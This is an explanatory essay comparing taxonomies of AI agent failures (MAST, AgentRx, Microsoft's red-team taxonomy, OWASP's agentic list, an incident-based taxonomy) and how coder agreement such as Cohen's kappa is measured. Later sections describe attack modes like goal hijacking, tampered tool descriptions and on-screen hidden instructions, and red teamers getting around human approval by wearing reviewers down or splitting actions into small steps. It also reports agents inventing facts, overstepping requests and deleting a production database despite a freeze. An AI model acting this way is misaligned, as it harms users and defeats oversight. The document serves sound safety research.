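# Why studies of AI agent failures use different categories, and what that does to cumulative safety knowledge

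## What a failure taxonomy is and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools or other software. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report, search a program's files, edit some of them, run the tests and edit again. A trace is the step-by-step record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Researchers who study failed runs usually begin by reading traces and sorting what they find into categories.

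A failure taxonomy is an organised set of defined categories, each of which stands for a failure mode. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring way in which an agent's run departs from its intended outcome. One of its examples is "premature reasoning truncation", in which the agent breaks off a chain of reasoning before reaching an answer. The codebook is the set of written rules for when each category applies, and a coder is the person or other language model that applies them.

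Research teams have mostly written their own taxonomies, so their failure counts are hard to combine. How much that matters depends on what the categories are for and on what counts as agreement between two coders or two taxonomies.

### What the categories are for

The simplest use of a failure taxonomy is counting. A team with a thousand failed runs wants to know which kinds of failure are common before it decides what to work on. But it first has to choose a unit of analysis, the thing that receives a label. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub and labelled the "failure episodes" in them. Each episode was one occurrence of one fault, together with its symptom and context. The 467 reports and code changes yielded 1,196 episodes, and 301 of the 467 yielded more than one. Giving each report or code change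 a single label would have produced fewer than half as many failures, and quite possibly a different ranking of the common ones.

Categories also help diagnose a failure and determine who should fix it. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the call fails, and the agent keeps retrying. The failure would look the same to a user whether the agent had ignored a clear error message or had sent a valid request to an outside service whose interface had changed. Li and colleagues attribute the first case to the agent, and the remedy is retry limits and better monitoring. They attribute the second to the agent's environment, and the remedy is to track interface versions.

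Finally, naming a failure mode can help warn others about it. Many methods for improving agents have a language model write a free-text critique of each failed run. Cemri and colleagues point out that this critique may well contain the cause, but the system discards it with the run and has to diagnose the same failure again when it recurs. A category with a stable name and definition can be reused in later runs or by other teams.

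A scheme can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, sorting failures by who must fix them helps an engineering team divide its work, but doesn't help users much if they want to know what damage to expect.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems had a similar problem with confused terminology long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004 after discussions that went back to 1980, defines three terms in ways that much later work has used. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

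An agent is asked to book a train for 3 May. A calendar tool returns the date as 03/05, the agent writes 5 March in its notes, and it buys a ticket for the wrong day. The ambiguous date format is a fault, the wrong date in the notes is an error, and the wrong ticket is the failure. If the agent had confirmed the date with the user before paying, it would have corrected the error and avoided the failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure, because redundancy catches them or a later step overwrites the bad value. A study that labels errors inside traces therefore counts something different from a study that labels failed runs, even if both have "failure" in their titles.

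The scheme also makes studies harder to compare, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The calendar tool's maintainers could reasonably record the ambiguous date as a failure of their product, while the agent's developers record it as an external fault. The right label depends on where the coder draws the boundary of the system, which could go in many places because an agent combines a model, prompts, memory and borrowed tools. Failures also tend to result from several faults. In this example, the developers had also left out a confirmation step. If a codebook permits only one cause per failure, the coder has to judge which one to record.

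Software engineering has tried to standardise these terms and categories, with mixed results. The *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (2010), published by the IEEE, a professional body of engineers, defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault as the manifestation of that error in software. This reverses the order used by Avižienis and colleagues, in which faults cause errors. The 2010 edition also stopped prescribing mandatory category values and let organisations choose their own, and the IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), developed at IBM, is more practical. The programmer who corrects a defect classifies it by the kind of correction it needed, and the pattern of counts then shows which stage of development needs attention.

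### Agreement, translation and real differences

People who discuss taxonomies often confuse three questions. Reliability is whether coders who apply the same scheme to the same cases give them the same labels. Mapping is whether two schemes draw their boundaries in the same places, so that a table could translate one scheme's categories into the other's. Li and colleagues examined mapping by looking for counterparts to their own failure types in an earlier taxonomy of multi-agent failures from Berkeley. Validity is whether a category picks out a real difference, for instance in cause or remedy.

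High reliability does not show that a taxonomy's categories are useful or that its counts can be compared with another taxonomy's. Coders would agree almost every time on a category called "failed tool call", because they need only look for an error code in the trace. But the category would combine agents that ignore error messages with agents whose outside service has changed, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the count about what to repair. If a second team split these cases by responsibility and its coders agreed just as well, both teams could report excellent reliability, but nobody could convert the first team's count into the second team's categories without going back to the traces.

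Artstein, in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (2012), uses thermometers to explain reliability. If repeated readings from a mercury thermometer vary by 0.1°C and readings from an infrared one by 0.4°C, the mercury thermometer is more reliable, even if it always reads two degrees too high. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), warn that coders can also agree and be wrong, because two observers of the same event may share a prejudice. This concern deserves more weight when the coders are language models with similar training. Cemri and colleagues, who use four language models as coders, write that their agreement test shows a taxonomy to be "consistently applicable" but does not show that its categories are correct. They check correctness separately, against labels from human experts.

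It is less clear what would make a whole taxonomy correct. Cemri and colleagues deny that there is a true taxonomy for researchers to discover. If they are right, a taxonomy is valid only relative to a purpose, and the test of a category is whether it serves that purpose. The IBM work includes an early attempt at such a test. In one software component, defects that required a formal design change to fix rose to almost half of the total by the final period of testing. Chillarege and colleagues took this to suggest that the team should review the design again instead of testing harder. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is not very strong, because they chose a component they already knew had a troubled history and worked out afterwards what the team could have learned from the categories.

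Poor reliability, however, undermines every analysis that relies on the coded data. If coders disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data, so Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two coders agree, but it includes agreement by chance. Two coders who choose at random between two categories will agree half the time, and with three categories a third of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a category that covers 95% of cases, where two coders who guess in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of all cases.

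Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if they agree on every case, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each coder uses each category. If two coders each apply a category to 10% of cases, they would both apply it to 1% of cases by chance (0.10 × 0.10) and both withhold it from 81% (0.90 × 0.90), so their chance agreement is 82%.

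Suppose two coders read 100 failures and decide whether a certain category applies to each. They agree on 90 of the 100 in both columns below.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| Only coder A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

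The gap is easier to understand from the yes answers alone. Coder A put ten failures in the rare category, and coder B agreed on five of them. Coder A put 50 in the common category, and coder B agreed on 45. Artstein and Poesio show that when a category is rare, kappa is close to the fraction of one coder's yes answers that the other shares.

Statisticians disagree about whether this behaviour is a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat low kappa alongside high raw agreement as a paradox and recommend a different measure, the B-statistic. It is the sum of the squares of the two counts on which the coders agree, divided by the product of the coders' yes totals plus the product of their no totals. The rare category then gets (5² + 85²) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 90), or about 0.88, and the common one gets 0.81, which reverses their order under kappa.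 Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified. They view reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, and when nearly everything falls under one category, coders can agree often without distinguishing anything.

Artstein and Poesio's argument seems stronger for agent failures. If coder A applies the rare category to ten of 100 failures and coder B never applies it, raw agreement is 90% and the B-statistic is 0.90, but kappa is 0. Some of the failures that matter most for safety may be rare, so a measure is of little use if it is high even when one coder never identifies them.

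Kappa depends on how common the category is in the sample, so two studies' kappas are not directly comparable. A team that tests its codebook on a sample in which half the traces show some failure mode will tend to get a higher kappa than an equally skilled team that tests the same codebook on ordinary traces, where the mode is rare. One remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to the statisticians Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. For the rare category above, these figures are 50% and 94%. Researchers often leave them out, although reporting them takes no extra work.

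Cohen's formula covers two coders. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more by calculating the share of coder pairs who agree on each case and estimating chance agreement from all the coders' labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which allows for missing labels and for treating some disagreements as worse than others. Researchers have to decide how much worse, and different decisions give different alphas for the same labels.

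Papers often translate the resulting number into a word. The usual words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the scale to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and described its divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Researchers in content analysis, where coders classify texts, follow a stricter convention that goes back to Krippendorff. They want values above 0.8 and allow only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore too low for even a tentative conclusion by their convention, although Landis and Koch would call it "substantial". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art" in their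 review of a decade of practice in computational linguistics.

None of these coefficients means much unless the coders worked independently. Krippendorff's conditions, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, include written instructions fixed in advance, stated criteria for choosing the coders, and no consultation between them. Coders who discuss the hard cases, or who have worked together for years, may agree for reasons that aren't in the codebook. Cemri and colleagues' test departs from these conditions. Their four models first agree on which errors occurred in a trace, they build up shared decision rules over successive rounds, and if agreement is too low, the procedure revises the taxonomy and runs again. This is a sensible way to improve a codebook, but the final kappa shows that coders who have resolved their differences can apply the scheme, which is a weaker result than showing that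 coders who had never conferred could.

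## Categories built from execution traces

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the failure taxonomy that later studies most often use for comparison. Its coders also went through rounds of negotiation before they agreed. MAST comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Berkeley. They read execution traces to find out why multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on one task and exchange messages, often scored barely better than a single agent.

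### How the Berkeley team found its categories

The team used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of starting with hypotheses. They collected 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing programs, and AppWorld's agents operate simulated everyday apps. AG2 is a general framework, which the team ran on mathematics problems.

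Six annotators began with open coding. They wrote a short description of each failure they found in a trace, compared it with their existing descriptions, and either reused one or added a new one. They stopped at what grounded theorists call saturation, when further traces turned up nothing new. Saturation holds only for the kind of system whose traces they read, so another hundred ChatDev runs would show them little about how an agent fails when it books flights.

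The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo work they have already finished | 15.7% |
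| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the exchange | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | The exchange restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
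| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Agents stop before the task is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all checks of the result | 8.2% |
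| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but do it badly | 9.1% |

These shares come from 1,642 traces of seven systems, which OpenAI's o1 language model labelled using the finished taxonomy. They add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. A run can carry several labels, and the team found that even successful runs can carry them. If a reviewing agent approves a program without testing it and the program happens to work, an annotator could still record incomplete verification. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an error that never became a failure. The table therefore does not show that step repetition caused 15.7% of runs to fail.

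### From 0.24 to 0.88

The reliability figure usually cited for MAST is a kappa of 0.88. According to an earlier version of the preprint, the Berkeley team first had three annotators label the same five traces with a draft of the taxonomy. Their kappa was only 0.24, well below "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. They discussed their disagreements and revised the taxonomy, changing definitions and splitting, merging, adding or deleting modes. They then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another set. The 0.88 is the average of these last two rounds.

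The October 2025 version gives only the average, 0.88, which it attributes to "the final rounds". It omits the 0.24, the 0.92 and the 0.84. This is unfortunate, because someone who reads only the later version cannot tell that the same annotators began not far above chance, or how much rewriting it took to reach 0.88.

The annotators tested the new definitions on traces they had not yet discussed, so the improvement is evidence that they had learned to apply the definitions the same way to new material, rather than just remembering how they had settled old cases. But the three had also settled those definitions together, so part of their agreement may rest on knowledge that a fourth coder, given only the codebook, would lack. We can't use the 0.24 to predict how that coder would do, because it was measured with a draft and the later definitions may well be clearer. Agreement for a newcomer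 using the final codebook probably lies somewhere between 0.24 and 0.88.

The team ran one more human test on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to build the taxonomy, and found agreement of 0.79. This suggests that the definitions are not tied to the five original systems, but the test did not vary how the coders were trained. The paper's introduction also makes it easy to mistake the 0.79 for the model annotator's score, which is a separate figure.

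All the shares in the table depend on the model annotator. The team gave o1 the trace, the definitions and some worked examples, and compared its labels with those of human experts. It matched them on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the labels the experts had given, and 83% of the labels it gave matched theirs. Without the worked examples, kappa fell to 0.58. Because the model had no access to the annotators' discussions, the 0.58 is the study's closest estimate of how well a newcomer would do with the written definitions alone. It is a rough estimate, since a model may also do badly because it loses its place in a very long trace. Still, the large improvement from a few examples suggests that the definitions left out part of what the annotators knew.

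The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because an annotator that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time. Together, the model's figures imply that the experts marked a mode as present in only about 16% of decisions. The 0.88 also rests on little data. Five traces and 14 modes give 70 yes-or-no decisions, and if 16% of them are "yes", there are only about 11 positive cases across the 14 modes. At that rate, a kappa of 0.92 corresponds to one or two disagreements between a pair of coders, and a kappa of 0.84 to about three. Some modes must have come up rarely, if at all. Information withholding accounts for fewer than one label in a hundred, and the 0.88 is no evidence that anyone can recognise it reliably.

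### Failures that better design could fix

The Berkeley team looked for failures that better system design could prevent and set aside those that simply reflected the limits of the underlying model. This made sense for improving multi-agent systems without waiting for a better model, but it affects all of MAST's counts, because the taxonomy has no mode for a wrong calculation or an invented fact. If one agent multiplies two numbers incorrectly and a second agent checks the result and approves it, the first mistake has no obvious label, while the second is "incorrect verification". MAST's percentages therefore can't show that agents fail mainly through poor organisation, since the taxonomy was designed around failures of that kind. Experiments are needed to establish whether redesign prevents these failures, and the redesigns the team tried left many of them in place.

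The name of the largest group now reflects the same assumption. The October 2025 version renamed it from "specification issues" to "system design issues". The old name fit poorly, since step repetition and lost conversation history are hardly problems of specification, but the new one implies a cause that the coder never checks. To record step repetition, a coder only has to see that agents have repeated a step. The agents may have repeated it because the designers set no stopping rule or because the model is bad at tracking its own progress, but the coder records both as system design issues.

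The taxonomy had changed more before that. A workshop paper by the same group, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and listed 18 failure modes in four categories. One of these, "organizational breakdowns", has no direct successor among the later three categories. The NeurIPS abstract for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* already has the 14 modes and the 0.88 figure, but it describes a dataset of just over 1,000 traces and still uses the name "specification issues".

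The groups' shares also changed. In the spring 2025 version, specification issues made up 41.77% of labels, inter-agent misalignment 36.94% and task verification 21.30%. By October the figures were 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. The team had changed the number and mix of traces in the meantime, so the new figures don't show that agents had got better at working together. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), published eight months after the revision, still quotes the older figures and the old group name. Two authors can therefore cite different versions of MAST correctly and disagree about both the name and the size of its largest group.

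### One critical failure per run

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used the same method in *AGENTRX* but arrived at very different categories because they asked a different question: where did a failed run become impossible to save? They define the critical failure as the first one from which the agent does not recover, and give each run exactly one label, for that failure. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents the work as a debugging aid because the real cause of a failure tends to be hard to find among its consequences in a long record.

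The February 2026 version covers 115 failed runs from three settings. In τ-bench, a single agent handles a shop's orders under a written policy. Flash is a team of agents that diagnoses recurring incidents in Microsoft's production systems. Magentic-One, which the Berkeley team had used for its 0.79 test, handles open-ended tasks on the web and in files. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later fixed. Then they worked backwards from the bad outcome to the earliest failure that was never fixed. This took more than 20 minutes a run and nearly 43 hours in total.

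They arrived at nine mutually exclusive categories. The last three columns show each category's share of the critical failures in each setting.

| Category | What happened at the critical step | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required step or added one | 10.3% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Invention of new information | It made up, altered or dropped information | 0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
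| Invalid invocation | It called a tool with missing or malformed inputs | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's result | 24.1% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misread the user's goal and planned for the wrong one | 24.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information it needed | 27.6% | 19% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | No tool existed for the request | 6.9% | 0% | 6.8% |
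| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked it | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| System failure | A tool or connection was down | 3.4% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

Several of these categories have no counterpart in MAST. Blocked websites, dead connections and missing tools are not failures of cooperation between agents, and misreading a tool result is close to the kind of model limitation that the Berkeley team excluded. Yet misread tool results are the largest category in two of the three settings. MAST's verification group is almost absent. A checker that approves a bad answer usually does so after the run has gone wrong, so the rule of recording the first unrecovered failure tends to miss the checker's error.

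A later revision of the study, which covers 170 runs from 11 task settings, reports an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, with the three pairs of annotators scoring between 0.87 and 0.93. The annotators then used their remaining disagreements to refine the definitions, so this figure too comes from people who were still building the codebook. It is close to MAST's 0.88, but the tasks are quite different. A MAST coder makes 14 separate yes-or-no judgments about a whole run, while an AgentRx coder picks one of nine categories for a single critical failure, and a mistake about when the run became unrecoverable can easily lead to the wrong category.

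Models often fail to match the annotators on that choice. With its best settings for each kind of task, the automated version of AgentRx picked the annotators' category in 40% of τ-bench runs, 60% of Flash runs and 37% of Magentic-One runs. These rates are lower than the 94% for MAST's annotator largely because AgentRx's question has no common answer, like "no" in MAST, that would be right most of the time.

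One comparison in the paper suggests that the choice of critical step depends heavily on how the term is defined. Barke and colleagues took their 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, a data set in which another team had already marked the step at fault. The two teams chose the same step in only 16 of the 44 runs. In one of the other runs, the Who&When annotators marked a failure that the agents recovered from by handing the job from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The agents failed for good later, when one of them invented a file path. Barke and colleagues see this as a sign that their own definition is more precise. That may be so in this run, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of different definitions from ordinary disagreement between annotators.

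### Why careful teams end up with different categories

Suppose a team of agents plans a day out. A museum's website blocks the search agent, which tries the same page four more times and then makes up the opening hours. The planning agent builds the day around those hours, a checking agent approves the plan, and the user arrives to find the museum closed. A MAST coder would probably record step repetition and incorrect verification, while an AgentRx coder would probably record the invention of information, because the search agent could still have looked elsewhere after the block. Both coders would be applying their categories correctly, but their records would have no categories in common.

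Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* to show developers what to repair. They drew it from AgentFail, their data set of 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms for building agents with little programming. They call MAST's step repetition "merely a surface-level symptom", since a developer who learns that an agent repeated itself still doesn't know what to change. Their own categories are causes, such as poor prompt design or missing input validation, and each comes with a repair. In 32% of their failures, the problem became visible in a different component from the one at fault, so a coder who labels what is visible will often label the wrong component.

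The criticism is fair, but causes are harder to code than symptoms. A trace can show that an agent repeated a step, but explaining why requires knowing what would have happened under different conditions, which the trace does not record. The two most common causes in AgentFail are limits of knowledge or reasoning and poor prompts. Often either a stronger model or a clearer prompt would have prevented the failure, so the "root cause" depends on which fix the coder considers more natural. One of these two causes is also close to what the Berkeley team excluded from the start. Ma and colleagues discussed their labels until everyone agreed, which gives a clean data set but no measure of how often the annotators initially disagreed.

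Even teams that look for causes can locate them by different rules. Ma and colleagues look for the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, while Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure that the agent did not recover from. The two rules usually lead to the same action, but they can differ when a run contains two independent mistakes, each enough to spoil the result. The first mistake is then the critical failure under Barke and colleagues' rule, but strictly speaking there is no decisive action under Ma and colleagues' rule, because the run would still fail if only one mistake were corrected.

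Categories built from traces depend first on which systems produced the traces. AgentRx's guardrail category accounts for a fifth of critical failures in Magentic-One and none in τ-bench or Flash, so a team that had read only runs from those two settings would not have thought of it. MAST's categories likewise reflect the systems it drew on, in which agents share a workspace and a common process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that belong to different people and keep their information private, and finds that three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise there. Those three make up about 21% of all MAST labels in the October 2025 figures. The failures in that setting also require categories that MAST lacks, such as one for cases where nobody discovers a capability of another person's agent.

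The unit of analysis can change the ranking of failures even within a single data set. Before choosing one critical failure per run, the AgentRx annotators marked 386 failures in the 115 runs, 295 of them in Magentic-One. Magentic-One therefore accounts for 76% of failures if every marked failure counts, but 38% if each run counts once. Failures typical of long web tasks will therefore look twice as important when every failure counts. MAST's rule falls between these two because it counts each failure mode at most once per run but can count several modes in the same run.

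Whether to allow several labels depends partly on what researchers believe about failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows them because several causes can interact in one failure. This seems to describe failures accurately, and the museum trip is an example. The invented opening hours would have done no harm if the checking agent had called the museum, but a record with one label per run would omit the checker. However, a list of labels leaves the developer to work out which problem to deal with first. A single label settles that but discards the other causes.

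Most of these decisions follow from who will use the result. The Berkeley team wrote for people who design multi-agent systems and want to know which weaknesses recur across many systems, so it made sense to allow several labels per run and leave out the model's own limits. The Microsoft group wrote for an engineer with one broken run and limited time who needs to know where to start reading. Ma and colleagues wrote for people who build workflows on a platform and can change a prompt or add a check but cannot retrain the model. None of the three had much reason to record how the failure affected the agent's user, and their categories would not distinguish a wasted trip to a museum from a wrong dose of medicine.

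## Categories built from threat models, red teaming and incident records

Security teams start with what an attacker could make an agent do, often before anyone has tried it. People who keep incident databases start with reports that an AI system harmed somebody or caused a controversy. In both cases, the agent may have completed its task. An agent that books the right flight but also sends the customer's passport number to a stranger would pass most benchmarks, and a taxonomy drawn only from failed runs would have no category for the leak.

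### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. This work is separate from AgentRx, the debugging work by other Microsoft researchers. The team distinguished security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure harms users or society, for example when an agent serves some users worse than others without being told to. The team also labelled failure modes "novel" if they occur only in agents, like a breakdown in the messages between them, and "existing" if they also occur in other AI systems, like bias or invented facts.

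The split between safety and security depends on a failure's consequences rather than its cause, so one attack can belong on both sides. In the team's own case study, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to extract data, which breaches confidentiality and also harms whoever the data belongs to. "Novel" is an odd property to sort by, because it depends on what researchers had seen by 2025 rather than on the cause, and it doesn't help anyone recognise the failure in a trace.

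It is also unclear how many of the original modes anyone had observed. In 2025 the team wrote that it began by cataloguing failures from attacks on Microsoft's own agents, then refined the catalogue with help from colleagues and outside practitioners. Microsoft's June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and based on interviews, early experience and threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone could attack a system. The two accounts are compatible, but the first suggests that more of the modes came from observed failures.

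The revision added seven modes.

| New failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool from outside carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check |
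| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a long session skews the agent's later reasoning |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example by tampering with a tool's description |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, system prompt or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

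Changes in the technology prompted several of the new categories. OpenClaw, a free agent framework launched in January 2026, spread very quickly, and a security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, had also become common, and 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software were published in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into commercial use, and the first version had no category for attacks on these agents.

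The team's other reason was the year it had spent attacking deployed agents. The attacks confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not expected. The announcement lists the additions but not the disproved predictions, which would have been at least as informative.

The new modes overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in the description of an outside tool, a coder could classify the attack as supply chain compromise or MCP abuse, and also as goal hijacking if the instructions give the agent a new goal. This matters little for the use Microsoft recommends, in which a team checks whether each mode could occur in its own system. At worst, the team considers the same weakness twice. But anyone counting attacks would need rules for choosing between the modes.

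The red team's findings are good evidence that these weaknesses exist in real products. Its attackers were most consistently successful at getting around human approval, which they did "at very high frequency". They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split an action into steps that each seemed too small to need review. But Microsoft doesn't report the number of attempts, and red teamers tend to go back to methods that work. "Very high frequency" therefore describes how often skilled attackers succeed when they try, and doesn't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use.

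### What counts as an entry in the OWASP list

OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed over more than a year, and the reviewers included representatives of the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Among the entries, OWASP highlights Agent Behavior Hijacking, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, and Identity and Privilege Abuse.

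Each entry in the OWASP list describes a risk and ways to reduce it, rather than an observed event. Tool Misuse would still be one entry if attackers misused agents' tools a thousand times next year, and it could reasonably stay on the list without any further attacks for as long as the weakness existed. OWASP presents its guidance as grounded in real attacks, and there is no reason to doubt that. But it selects the "most critical" risks, presumably by combining how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do, so readers cannot infer from the list which failures are common.

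Most of the list is about attackers, but the tenth entry, Rogue Agents, includes failures that could happen without one. In an online summary of the list, felipepenha describes the entry as covering loss of control and "emergent unsafe behaviors" that take an agent outside its guardrails or design.

Microsoft wanted its taxonomy to provide "a shared vocabulary". When OWASP released its Top 10, it published a comment from Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who praised the list for creating "a shared language". Security teams therefore have at least two sets of terms to choose from.

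Unlike records of past events, lists like these can include a failure before it hurts anyone. Microsoft's category for visual attacks, for example, was justified as soon as agents could read screens. But the lists give a merely conceivable attack the same standing as a frequent one.

### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

Incident databases collect reported events. Two of the main public ones are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Each entry summarises a case and links to media coverage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both databases to build a taxonomy of failures between agents and people.

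In June 2026 the two databases held 3,754 records. The researchers searched them for product names, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked reports and discarded 255 cases that lacked a real agent, an actual failure or harm, or a breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 cases.

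Two of their checks show that the record is patchy. They compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out, and found that 23 should have been included. If that rate holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 it included are roughly three quarters of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which supports the list of categories. The counts are less reliable, since the missed incidents may well be distributed differently across those categories.

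Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into categories, which the team revised over more than sixteen rounds. The same two then coded 139 incidents independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes. As with MAST, the coders had written the codebook they were testing. An incident could receive several labels, and the 695 incidents received 1,142 labels in total.

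The last column of the table shows how many incidents in each mode involved high autonomy, meaning the agent acted on its own while people only delegated, approved or observed. In low-autonomy incidents, a person took part at each step.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
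| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than they asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
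| | No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | They can't undo the action or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
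| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or skills | 54 | 5 |

These modes describe the person's situation more than the agent's mistake. In one case, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a Replit agent deleted a production database although the user had ordered a freeze on all changes. An engineer might call both a "destructive command". Wang and colleagues use the first to illustrate "no timely intervention", because the user had no time to act, and the second to illustrate "insufficient control", because the user's order had no effect. The distinction helps in designing controls, since an approval step before deletion would help in the first case, while the second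 requires a freeze that the agent cannot override.

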